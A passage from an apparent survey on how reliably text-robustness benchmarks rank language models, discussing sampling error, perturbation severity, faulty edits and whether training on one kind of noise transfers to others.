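Data from *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) can be used to test this formula. The researchers ranked 20 prompts for the same task by how well a model did with each. They repeated the ranking on five random sets of questions and correlated the rankings. The table shows the mean rho for sets of 50 and 200 questions, and the value the formula predicts for 200 questions from the result for 50.

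| Model | Benchmark | 50 questions | 200 questions, predicted | 200 questions, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Phi-3-mini | MMLU | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Five of the six predictions are within 0.04 of the measured value, so most of the instability in these rankings is consistent with ordinary sampling error. By the same formula, if a suite's drops have a reliability of 0.33 with 1,000 questions, the suite would need about 8,000 questions to reach 0.8.

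Du and colleagues also show that prompt rankings can have a high rho and still disagree on the best prompt. For Mistral on GSM8K, rankings from different sets of 200 questions had a mean rho of 0.88, but only two of the ten pairs had the same top prompt.

There is no standard minimum for reliability. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which studies the internal parts of language models, treats an effect as reliable if its two halves correlate at 0.6 or more. It treats the effect as unresolvable if the correlation is below 0.3, and warns against reading a small correlation as the absence of a relationship. The same warning applies to rankings of models by drop.

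Splitting the questions also removes the error that two suites share when their drops are calculated from the same clean score. Researchers can calculate one suite's drops on the first half of the questions and the other suite's drops on the second half, so that no clean answer enters both. Suppose each suite's drops correlate at 0.4 between the two halves, and one suite's drops on one half correlate at 0.2 with the other suite's drops on the other half. Dividing 0.2 by √(0.4 × 0.4) gives an estimated true correlation of 0.5. The estimate becomes erratic when the within-suite correlations are low, but averaging over many random splits makes it steadier.

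Bootstrapping shows how uncertain a ranking or rho is. It draws questions at random from the suite, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, then ranks the models again, and repeats this many times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. Treating five paraphrases each of 200 questions as 1,000 separate questions would make the results look more precise than they are. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and grouped confidence intervals from the output of common evaluation programs.

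*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures a benchmark's stability by bootstrapping, as the mean tau between model rankings from 100 random samples. Full benchmarks scored 0.59, so two samples ordered about one in five pairs of models differently on average. These rankings were by accuracy, and rankings by accuracy drop on the same questions would probably be even less stable.

Qian and colleagues raised the score to 0.69 by keeping only about 35% of the questions. They favoured questions that separate models well and that larger models rarely get wrong when smaller models from the same family get them right. This makes the ranking more stable partly by building in the expected order, with larger models above smaller ones. A robustness suite that selected its questions this way could fail to detect cases where a larger model is less robust than a smaller one.

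A published ranking should also show which models are tied. On SQuAD, four of the 23 models lost 4.2 points to synonym changes and three lost 5.3. The standard errors are about 1 point, so if the errors are independent, two drops must differ by about 2.8 points to be significantly different. Only 25 of the 253 pairs of models differ by that much, and 18 of those pairs include gemma-3-270m. On MMLU, a difference of about 1 point is significant, and nearly half of the pairs among the 20 stronger models differ by more than that.

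Adding more questions cannot make up for testing too few models. To be significant at the 5% level, rho must reach about 0.74 with eight models, as in Brittlebench, and about 0.89 with six. Two suites that measure the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.5, would usually produce a rho below both thresholds.

A correlation shows that two suites disagree only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below the highest correlation that their reliabilities allow, so a non-significant correlation is not enough on its own. With eight models and a rho of 0, the interval reaches up to about 0.7, so the suites could still measure the same thing and correlate at only 0.5 because of noise. With 30 models and a rho of 0, the interval stops at about 0.36, which would rule that out.

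## How the choice of transformation, severity and number of versions changes a ranking

Even with unlimited questions, and so no sampling error, two suites could rank the same models differently because they use different settings. Suppose two invented models have these accuracies when each question contains s typos:

A = 90 − 2s and B = 88 − 0.2s²

Model A loses two points with every typo. Model B loses very little at first and then deteriorates quickly.

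| Typos per question | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0 | 87.8 | A |
| 5 | 80.0 | 83.0 | B |
| 10 | 70.0 | 68.0 | A |

The curves cross at s = 5 ± √15, so B leads from two typos to eight, and A leads outside that range. A suite that uses five typos per question would rank B first and one that uses ten would rank A first, and both rankings would be correct for the severity tested. Ranking by drop in accuracy gives a different result, because B loses less than A at every severity up to nine typos and the two tie at ten.

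### Severity as a curve

Image recognition researchers have studied this problem more than text researchers have. They usually fix one limit on how far each pixel may change, then report the share of images a classifier gets wrong when an attacker may make any change within that limit. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting this share for every possible limit instead.

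Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found real classifiers whose error curves cross as the allowed change to each pixel grows. They compared four training methods meant to improve robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, had the lowest error of the four (38%) when each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of its range. It came third at 4/255, with 68% error, and last at 8/255, with 92%. All three limits are within the range researchers commonly use.

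Testing a few more severities does not fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues proved that, for any two non-overlapping sets of severity limits, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier wins at every limit in the first set and loses at every limit in the second. The proof does not show how often this happens in practice. Of the 22 recent robustness papers they checked, 12 reported only one limit.

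Text has no unit of severity as natural as the distance between pixel values in images. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced RobTest, a toolkit that reports a model's accuracy at seven degrees of change, from 0.05 to 0.6. The degree is the share of characters changed for typos by malicious users, and the share of words changed, with one edit per word, for typos by ordinary users. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, RoBERTa-base's average accuracy under random typos of degree 0.3 was 65.5% when the degree was measured in characters and 89.0% when it was measured in words. Two suites that both report "30% typos" may therefore be very different tests.

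RobTest's results also include a real example of crossing curves. The table shows the accuracy of two sizes of RoBERTa on 1,000 stories from AG's News, a dataset for sorting news into four categories. The typos are random, and the degree is the share of characters changed. "Average" and "worst" are the average and worst-case accuracy over at least 100 altered versions of each story at each degree.

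| Degree | Base, average | Large, average | Base, worst | Large, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| 0.05 | 93.4 | 94.8 | 67.3 | 78.4 |
| 0.1 | 90.4 | 93.7 | 45.3 | 68.3 |
| 0.2 | 75.3 | 89.0 | 13.6 | 33.1 |
| 0.3 | 51.9 | 77.8 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| 0.4 | 36.9 | 60.6 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 27.9 | 37.2 | 8.3 | 1.9 |

The large model leads by 23 points in worst-case accuracy at degree 0.1 and trails by 6 points at degree 0.6, but it leads in average accuracy at every degree.

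The smaller model's lead at high degrees is probably weak evidence that it is more robust. A model that put every unreadable story in the same category would classify about a quarter of them correctly in every version. If the smaller model falls back on one category more often than the large one, it will have the higher worst-case accuracy without understanding more of the text. Few of the stories were still readable at these degrees. When three annotators judged samples of altered texts that had fooled a model, they accepted 94% of those with typos of degree 0.1, but 26% at 0.3 and 6% at 0.5.

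RobTest combines the seven degrees into a final score that gives half the weight to the lightest change, a quarter to the next, and so on. The large model leads on this score, 61.1 to 47.7. Users can adjust the weights with a parameter, β. Chen and colleagues write that a smaller β puts more emphasis on heavy changes, but in their formula a smaller β puts more emphasis on light ones.

In the image studies, error can never fall as the limit rises, because a higher limit still allows all the smaller changes. With random changes to text, error can fall as severity rises. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of changes per prompt for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, typos lowered accuracy fairly steadily. Accuracy stayed level or fluctuated mildly as they padded prompts with more spaces or newlines, and fell more sharply with large numbers of quotation marks. A padding result at one severity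 therefore does not reliably predict the result at the next. Brittlebench's main results use five padding characters at each end of the prompt, and the models could rank differently with ten.

### Different transformations in the same family

Brittlebench's results for individual transformations show how much a ranking can depend on which transformations are chosen to represent a family. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks without worked examples. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the smallest drop. The first two transformations are word-level changes, and the last two are types of padding.

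| Model | Typos | Runs of extra spaces | Padding with quotation marks | Padding with spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28 (1) | 6.49 (7) | 1.87 (2) | −1.46 (1) |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 (7=) | 4.50 (4) | 0.77 (1) | −0.83 (2) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 (4) | 1.47 (2) | 4.64 (3) | 5.41 (7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 (5) | 1.23 (1) | 16.47 (7) | −0.04 (3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.27 (6) | 2.49 (3) | 7.17 (5) | 3.88 (6) |
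| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 (3) | 5.49 (5) | 6.65 (4) | 3.16 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 (2) | 5.56 (6) | 10.51 (6) | 6.31 (8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.32 (7=) | 9.42 (8) | 21.61 (8) | 3.56 (5) |

Claude Opus 4.5 loses the least accuracy of the eight models to typos and the second most to runs of extra spaces. The rank correlation (rho) between the typo and extra-space rankings is about −0.17, although both test word-level robustness. The rankings for the two kinds of padding agree better, with a rho of 0.43, but most of that agreement comes from the two commercial models, which do well on both. Among the six open-weight models, rho is −0.31.

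These correlations are imprecise because they cover only eight models, and some of the padding losses may come from answers that the scoring program could not read. But the changes in rank for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B correspond to large differences in points. Claude Opus 4.5 would rank first for robustness in a suite whose word-level family contained only typos, but next to last if that family contained only extra spaces.

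Romanou and colleagues score a model's brittleness as the share of the variation in its correctness that comes from changes to the prompt. They warn that a more aggressive set of perturbations would automatically raise this score. The score can therefore compare models tested on the same set, but it isn't a fixed property of a model.

### Combinations of changes

Users' messages often contain several kinds of noise at once, but most suites apply one change at a time. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions altered by two perturbations at once. Combining two usually lowered accuracy more than either did alone, and some pairs lowered it by as much as about 45%. By comparison, they report that their models' clean accuracies differed by roughly 2% to 10%.

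The order of the transformations also mattered. One possible reason is that the first change alters what the second acts on. For example, deleting function words such as "the" and then adding typos removes every "the", but adding the typos first may leave a misspelt "teh" that the deletion step misses. Two suites with the same pair of transformations could therefore produce different text.

These tests used only one model, so they do not show how combining changes affects a ranking. If the losses from separate changes added up, the single-change results would be enough to predict the order, but when losses compound, a model that does well on each change separately could do badly on both together.

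Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Four kinds of change at six levels each, including "none", give 6⁴ = 1,296 settings. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for the settings that reduce a model's performance most while keeping the text close to the original. A setting qualifies if no other setting does at least as well on both criteria and better on one.

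To check the search, they ran all 1,296 settings on each of four benchmarks. In the only benchmark in ordinary language, RoBERTa-base judged whether two questions from Quora meant the same thing, and the changes were synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation. When similarity to the original was measured by overlapping characters, 13 settings qualified. Of these, 11 combined two or more kinds of change, so a suite that tested one kind at a time would have missed them.

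On this benchmark, a simpler genetic algorithm found the qualifying settings sooner on average than TESTNAV's own search method. When the similarity measure came from a language model instead, the fastest method was a greedy search, which keeps moving to the best neighbouring setting.

Arif and colleagues tested one model per benchmark, so they did not produce a ranking. If researchers compared models by running such a search separately for each one, they would find each model's own weak points but test the models on different text. For a fairer comparison, they could pool the settings found for all the models and test every model on all of them.

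### How many versions of each question

The number of versions per question can reverse a ranking by worst-case accuracy. Suppose model C answers the same 88% of questions correctly however they are worded, and gets the rest wrong. Its worst-case accuracy is 88% with any number of versions. Model D has an independent 97% chance of answering each version of any question correctly, so its worst-case accuracy with m versions is 0.97ᵐ. D therefore ranks above C with up to four versions and below it with five or more.

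| Versions per question | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0 | 97.0 |
| 4 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| 5 | 88.0 | 85.9 |
| 24 | 88.0 | 48.1 |
| 100 | 88.0 | 4.8 |

Increasing the number of versions from four to five moves Model D from first to second. Its average accuracy is 97% with any number of versions, so a suite that averages over versions would always rank it first.

Real models fall between these extremes because their errors tend to cluster on the same questions. Under the lightest malicious typos in RobTest, RoBERTa-base had an average accuracy of 90.1% on SST-2 and a worst-case accuracy of 35.5%. If its errors had been independent across 100 versions, its worst-case accuracy would have been practically zero. Adding versions lowers a model's worst-case accuracy less when its errors cluster more, and the amount of clustering can differ between models with the same average accuracy.

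Suites with different numbers of versions can still be compared if they publish results for each version. Suppose a model answers c of a question's m versions correctly. The chance that k versions drawn at random from the m are all correct is

c(c − 1)…(c − k + 1) / m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1).

If a model is right on nine of a question's ten versions, it has a 60% chance of being right on all four versions drawn at random from those ten. Averaging this chance over questions gives the expected worst-case accuracy for that number of versions, so a suite with ten versions per question can report a figure comparable with that of a suite with four. This removes the effect of the number of versions, but not the effect of differences in their content.

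### Random, searched and reused changes

Searching for changes that make a model fail is similar to running a worst-case test with many versions, because each attempt gives the model another chance to fail. A model that fails on 3% of random versions, independently each time, would fail at least once in 100 attempts on 95% of questions. Two suites that allow the same edits can therefore produce very different failure rates if one searches longer.

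RobTest lets users compare random changes with targeted ones. To make targeted changes, it hides each word in turn, measures how much the model's confidence shifts, and then edits the words that affect it most. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-base on SST-2 when typos changed a tenth of the characters.

| Typos | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.5 | 13.5 |
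| Targeted | 60.0 | 45.0 |

Targeted typos do more harm than untargeted ones on average, but less in the worst case. Chen and colleagues suggest that the worst case is milder because targeting only certain words leaves fewer versions to try. Whether targeted typos are the harder test therefore depends on whether the suite reports the average result across versions or the worst one.

The type of typo and the accuracy measure can also affect which model comes first. On Jigsaw, a hate-speech test, RoBERTa-base had slightly better final scores than RoBERTa-large on random typos, in both average and worst-case accuracy. On targeted typos, RoBERTa-base was slightly ahead in average accuracy, but RoBERTa-large was ahead by 2.2 points in worst-case accuracy. With 1,000 texts, these gaps could be sampling error.

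A separate search for each model has another drawback. If a model withstands light edits, the search goes on to other, often heavier edits, which are more likely to change the correct answer. The more robust model may therefore face more unfair questions.

Changes found against one model and reused on others avoid this but, like AdvGLUE's, tend to favour models unlike the one attacked. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose an option, judge a statement or give a score instead of writing a reply. It used a model called Jev to build about 10,000 text edits for 1,332 items, then tried the same edits on five other models. At least one edit made Jev fail on 69.7% of the items it had originally answered correctly, compared with 38.9% to 51.9% for the other models. Jev may be less robust than the rest, but it would probably have come last anyway because the edits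 were fitted to it.

Their image tests separate these two explanations better because they include models that played no part in building the changes. The table gives failure rates for two of these models, OneJev-4B and StandardOne-8B. The common changes are noise, blur, brightness, compression and lower resolution. The optimised changes are tiny pixel adjustments designed to make three other models fail. A failure counts only if two outside models both still answered correctly on the changed image.

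| Model | Common changes | Changes optimised against other models |
|---|---|---|
| OneJev-4B | 25.4% | 32.4% |
| StandardOne-8B | 47.0% | 6.2% |

StandardOne-8B is much less robust than OneJev-4B to common changes and much more robust to the optimised ones. It had the highest failure rate of five models in the first test and the lowest of seven in the second. One plausible reason is that OneJev-4B works more like the three attacked models, so changes designed for them affect it too. (The first test also included a second format of the same questions, which could account for part of the difference.)

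Lan and colleagues kept 141 text edits in their final set, favouring those that fooled more of six models. They then used the edits to test those six models and 24 others. A ranking of all 30 would put the six models used for selection at a disadvantage, so Lan and colleagues mark them separately in their results.

### Changes that alter the correct answer

Edits that change the correct answer but not the answer key penalise models for reading the text properly, which can reverse a ranking even if few edits are faulty. Suppose careful model E answers 95% of questions correctly, original or altered. Careless model F answers 93% of the originals correctly and always repeats its original answer, whatever the edit. If 5% of the edits change the correct answer, the results are as follows, ignoring lucky matches:

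| Model | Original questions | Altered questions, old answer key | Altered questions, corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 95.0 | 90.3 | 95.0 |
| F | 93.0 | 93.0 | 88.4 |

Model F comes first and seems perfectly robust with the old key, but model E leads by almost seven points with the corrected one. The old key puts F ahead once more than about 2% of the edits are faulty.

Many automatic attacks far exceed that share. In an SST-2 example from Chen and colleagues, an attack changed "I love the way" to "I hate the way" but kept "positive" as the correct answer. Annotators who checked the output of three well-known kinds of attack accepted only 20% to 32% of the altered texts.

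The share of valid edits also depends on the kind of change. When annotators checked RobTest edits that affected 30% of the words, they judged all the altered word endings valid, but only 20% of the synonym swaps. Even when 5% of the words changed, they judged only 44% of the synonym swaps valid. These figures overstate the problem for a suite as a whole, because the annotators saw only edits that had fooled a model, and edits that change the answer are especially likely to do that. Still, a family with many faulty edits penalises models that track meaning closely more than a family with few does, so the two families could rank models differently even if models resisted both equally well.

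Suites usually limit which edits they allow to try to remove faulty ones, but the limits also change what the test measures. A common rule rejects an altered text if a program scores it as too different from the original. Chen and colleagues point out that this rule can reject sentences a real user might type, such as a readable one with two misspelt words. A suite with this rule would be easier for models that are weak on typos. Chen and colleagues also compared several automatic rules with the annotators' verdicts. Measures of similarity, grammar and fluency did not consistently match the verdicts on validity, and the amount of text changed was a better indicator.

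In the DecisionRobust text tests, excluding edits that failed an answer check changed the ranking substantially. An edit passed only if two outside language models, working without the answer key, both gave the original answer to the altered item. The table shows the percentage of items each model failed, counting either all edits or only those that passed. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the fewest failures.

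| Model | All edits | Edits that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Bosun | 38.9 (1) | 22.5 (5) |
| OpenJEV | 45.4 (2) | 12.8 (2) |
| AutoTrust | 48.8 (3) | 12.5 (1) |
| KEV | 49.1 (4) | 20.0 (4) |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9 (5) | 19.5 (3) |
| Jev | 69.7 (6) | 36.6 (6) |

Bosun falls from first to fifth, and the two rankings have a rho of 0.31. Without Jev, rho is −0.20. Some gaps in the last column are small, but the ten-point gap between Bosun and AutoTrust is too large to attribute to chance. For about three quarters of the items AutoTrust failed, none of the edits that caused the failure passed the check, compared with about two fifths for Bosun. One would expect this if some edits changed the correct answer and AutoTrust gave the new answer more often than Bosun did.

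The comparison is imperfect because each model's percentage covers only the items it originally answered correctly. The check can also reject valid edits if the questions are too hard for the outside models. One task was to predict which way a market price would move, and most failures on it did not pass the check. An outside model could easily miss the recorded answer to such a question even if the question had not been edited. Running the same check on the unaltered items would show how many rejections come from the edits and how many from the difficulty of the questions.

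## Whether training against one kind of change helps with others

Developers can train a model on misspelt text so that it handles misspellings better. If the same training also helped with paraphrases, a higher score on one suite would be a reason to expect higher scores on others. Published experiments have had mixed results. In some, training on one kind of change helped with a second kind almost as much as training on the second directly, while in others it made the model worse at the second.

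### The comparison a transfer experiment needs

To test for transfer, researchers train one copy of a model on text altered by family A and another copy on the same text unaltered. They then test both on family A and on a family B that neither copy met in training. A third copy, trained on B, shows how large a gain was available. Let S(A, B) be the score on B after training on A, and S(0, B) the score on B after training on unaltered text. The share of the available gain that transfers is

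T(A→B) = (S(A, B) − S(0, B)) / (S(B, B) − S(0, B)).

A value of 1 means training on A helped with B as much as training on B itself did. A value of 0 means it didn't help, and a negative value means it did harm. The ratio becomes erratic when even training on B barely helps.

The copy trained on unaltered text is essential, because any further training can change how a model copes with altered text. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tested six code-writing models on programming problems with altered descriptions. Before any further training, the models solved an average of 6.2% of these problems. Training on altered examples raised this to 26.8%, and training on unaltered examples raised it to 26.3%. Comparing only with the original models would attribute the full gain of 20.6 percentage points to the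 alterations, although training on unaltered examples produced a gain of 20.1 points.

### Scrambled letters, typos and real spelling mistakes

The best-known transfer experiment predates today's chat models. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained programs that translate French, German and Czech into English and that build up each word from its letters. They altered the source text in five ways:

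- swapping two neighbouring letters inside a word ("noise" becomes "nosie")
- scrambling all the letters except the first and last ("nisoe")
- scrambling the whole word ("iones")
- replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide")
- substituting mistakes that people had really made, collected from sources such as Wikipedia corrections and language learners' essays.

The table gives their BLEU scores for French. BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation's.

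| Training text | Clean | Swaps | Inner scramble | Full scramble | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swaps | 39.0 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Inner scramble | 42.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| Full scramble | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
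| Natural errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Full scramble and keyboard typos | 39.2 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Full scramble, keyboard typos and natural errors | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on full scrambles improved scores on swaps 90% as much as training on swaps did. Training on swaps improved scores on full scrambles only 3% as much as training on full scrambles did. Training on scrambling, keyboard typos or natural errors gave almost no benefit on the other two, and in some cases it did harm. For example, training on full scrambles lowered the score on keyboard typos from 8.3 to 3.1 in French, from 6.4 to 3.0 in German and from 7.1 to 3.7 in Czech.

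Belinkov and Bisk examined the trained models' weights to explain these results. Each model processes a word through filters that cover six neighbouring letters at a time. After training on full scrambles, the weights within a filter were close to uniform, so the filter roughly added up the letters and ignored their order. This explains why the model could handle every kind of scramble. It probably also explains the harm, because a model that relies on which letters a word contains is more vulnerable to typos that introduce a wrong letter.

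A second design supports this reading, since its built-in resistance to scrambled letters did not protect it against keyboard typos. It represents each word by the average of its letters, so letter order cannot affect it. Trained only on clean French, it scored 34.3 on both clean and scrambled text, but 4.3 on text with keyboard typos.

Training on a mixture of all three broad kinds of noise gave the best average over the six tests in every language. In French its lead over the mixture without natural errors was small, 35.7 to 35.5, but only because three of the six tests are forms of scrambling. On natural errors alone, the full mixture scored 31.8 and the mixture without them scored 18.7. Mixed training made the models robust to the kinds of noise in the mixture, but training on two kinds did little to make them robust to the third.

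### Adding deletions and insertions

Training on artificial typos may have failed to help with natural errors because people make different kinds of errors. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural German errors and found that 34% were phonetic, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% were omitted letters. None of their artificial changes removes a letter.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, combined random deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps in the training text, applying each to 10% of the words and leaving 60% unchanged. They used no natural errors in training. On German text with as many natural errors as they could insert (39% of words), this training raised the model's score from 12.5 to 23.3, which recovered half of the loss caused by the errors. It recovered 28% of the loss in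 French and 21% in Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than a point.

They also trained models on each type alone and on every combination of three. The table shows the German scores on natural errors. For comparison, training on clean text gave 12.5 and training on all four types gave 23.3.

| Type of noise | Training on this type alone | Training on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.4 | 15.0 |
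| Insertion | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Substitution | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Swap | 14.0 | 23.1 |

Deletion matters most by both measures, which is expected if omitted letters are among the most common natural errors. Leaving substitution out of the mixture lowered performance by 3.1 points, even though training on it alone did slight harm. The amount of noise may partly explain this, since training on a single type altered only 10% of words, whereas the full mixture altered 40%. But it can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out swaps lowered performance by only 0.3 points.

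These comparisons are more informative than a comparison with the earlier study, because Karpukhin and colleagues also used a newer kind of model, milder noise and fresh errors on each pass through the training text, any of which could have helped.

The benefit did not extend to informal writing. On Reddit posts, the same training raised the score for French to English from 23.6 to 24.1 and lowered it for English to French from 21.1 to 20.6. Karpukhin and colleagues note that such posts contain few misspellings. They differ from edited text mainly in their new words, grammar, emoticons and abbreviations. A model is unlikely to learn abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique" from seeing words with one letter removed at random.

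### Edits that change the correct answer

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses edits that people wrote to change the correct answer, whereas perturbations are meant to preserve it. For example, if a passage describes children eating a pizza, "The children are eating something" follows from it, but the edited sentence "The children are drinking something" does not. The results are still useful here because Joshi and He trained models on one type of edit, tested them on others, and compared them with a model that wasn't trained on the edits.

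They trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 700 original examples and 700 edited versions. The comparison model was trained on the same number of examples, all unedited. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Training edits | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
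|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced words improved accuracy on replaced words but lowered it on all five other types of edit. Training on insertions helped with both insertions and deletions but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest type of edit, did not help with replaced phrases, but it reduced accuracy on the other types the least.

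Joshi and He offer a mathematical explanation for the losses. If every edit that changes the answer changes a verb, a model learns to rely on verbs and to discount other informative words, because those stay the same when the answer changes. They prove that, for a simple linear model, training on examples that edit too few of the informative features can make the model perform worse than training without edited examples.

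These losses did not occur on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where training on replaced words raised accuracy on all five types of change tested, by between 1.7 and 11.8 points. Accuracy on replaced phrases was higher after this training (80.8%) than after training on replaced phrases themselves (75.6%). The mix of training data may explain the difference between the tasks. Edited examples made up half of the training set in the first task but only 683 of 9,427 examples in BoolQ, where the ordinary examples could have kept the model using the other clues.

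### Overlap between two changes

These results suggest that transfer depends on how much two changes damage the same information in the input. Full scrambling removes all the information in letter order, so a model trained on it learns to do without that order and can also cope with swaps, which remove only a little of the information. A model trained only on swaps still relies on roughly correct order. Keyboard typos damage different information, so neither kind of training helps with them.

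Training on one kind of change can help with another even when the training data contains few examples of the second. A word of six different letters can be put in 720 orders, and only three of these are swaps of the kind that Belinkov and Bisk tested. A model trained on full scrambles therefore gets few examples of swaps, yet it handles them well because what it learns from scrambles also applies to swaps.

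Whether training on one kind of change helps with another also depends on how a model reads text. In *Learning Multi-level Dependencies for Robust Word Recognition*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) built a spelling corrector whose first stage ignores letter order, so it treats a scrambled word the same as the correct one. They trained a separate copy on each of four kinds of error (scrambled, missing, added and substituted letters) and tested every copy on all four. The copy trained only on substitutions recovered 91.7% of words in scrambled text, while the copy trained only on scrambling recovered 71.4% of words in text with substitutions.

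Wang and colleagues did not test an untreated copy, so these scores do not show how much each kind of training helped. Enchant, a dictionary-based spelling checker with no training, provides a rough comparison. It scored 79.8% on substitutions, higher than the corrector trained on scrambling. A copy trained on a mixture of all four types of noise averaged 94.1% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for the best copy trained on one type. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the small overlap between the types of noise.

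### How easily a model learns to detect a change

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, offer a different way to predict the benefit of training, based on a perturbation's learnability, meaning how easily a model learns to detect it. They divide the training texts into two groups at random, perturb some texts in one group, and train a model to tell the groups apart. Because the division is random, the perturbation is the only useful clue. Learnability is the model's accuracy on perturbed texts minus its accuracy on the same texts unperturbed, averaged over tests in which they perturbed between 0.1% and 100% of the group.

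Zhang and colleagues tested four models on eight perturbations and found that models lost more accuracy to the perturbations they could easily learn to detect. Spearman's rho between this learnability and robustness was between −0.64 and −0.82 on three datasets. Models also gained more from training on the more learnable perturbations, with a rho between 0.75 and 0.85.

The second finding partly follows from the first. Zhang and colleagues define robustness as perturbed accuracy minus clean accuracy, and the gain as perturbed accuracy after the extra training minus perturbed accuracy before it. If training restored perturbed accuracy to the clean level, the gain would equal the original loss, and anything that predicted one would predict the other. The severity of the change could also produce both findings, since a heavier change is easier to spot, lowers accuracy more and leaves more accuracy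 to regain. Zhang and colleagues argue that room for improvement is not the whole explanation, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that learnability causes robustness.

Their results are consistent with the overlap explanation but don't test it, because each model was trained and tested on the same perturbation. They do support the point that overlap depends on the model. On film reviews, shuffled word order was the hardest of the eight changes to detect for TextRNN, an older type of network, but the fourth easiest for BERT. Two changes that affect one model in the same way may therefore affect another model in different ways.

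Learnability might also mean that a model learns to recognise the traces of a perturbation and treat marked text differently, instead of learning to do without the damaged information. Training would then help only with perturbations that leave similar traces. One could test this by training a model to detect one perturbation and checking whether it also detects a second. If detection transferred between exactly the same pairs of perturbations as robustness did, recognition would be the more likely explanation.

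### Reward models trained on paraphrases

The strongest recent evidence of broad transfer concerns reward models, which score replies so that developers can train chat models to give better ones. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to an existing test in which a reward model must score the better of two replies higher. The transformations include paraphrases, typos, added quotation marks and reformatted answers to math problems.

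They then trained a reward model to give a reply and its paraphrase similar scores. If r(x, y) is the model's score for reply y to prompt x, s is the correct score and y′ is a paraphrase of y, training minimises the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

The first term penalises wrong scores, and the second penalises different scores for the same content. A larger α gives consistency more weight, and Wu and colleagues set it to 10. Paraphrase was the only transformation used in training. The table shows the percentage of the time that this model, and one trained on the first term alone, scored the better reply higher.

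| Category | Original, standard | Original, consistent | Transformed, standard | Transformed, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

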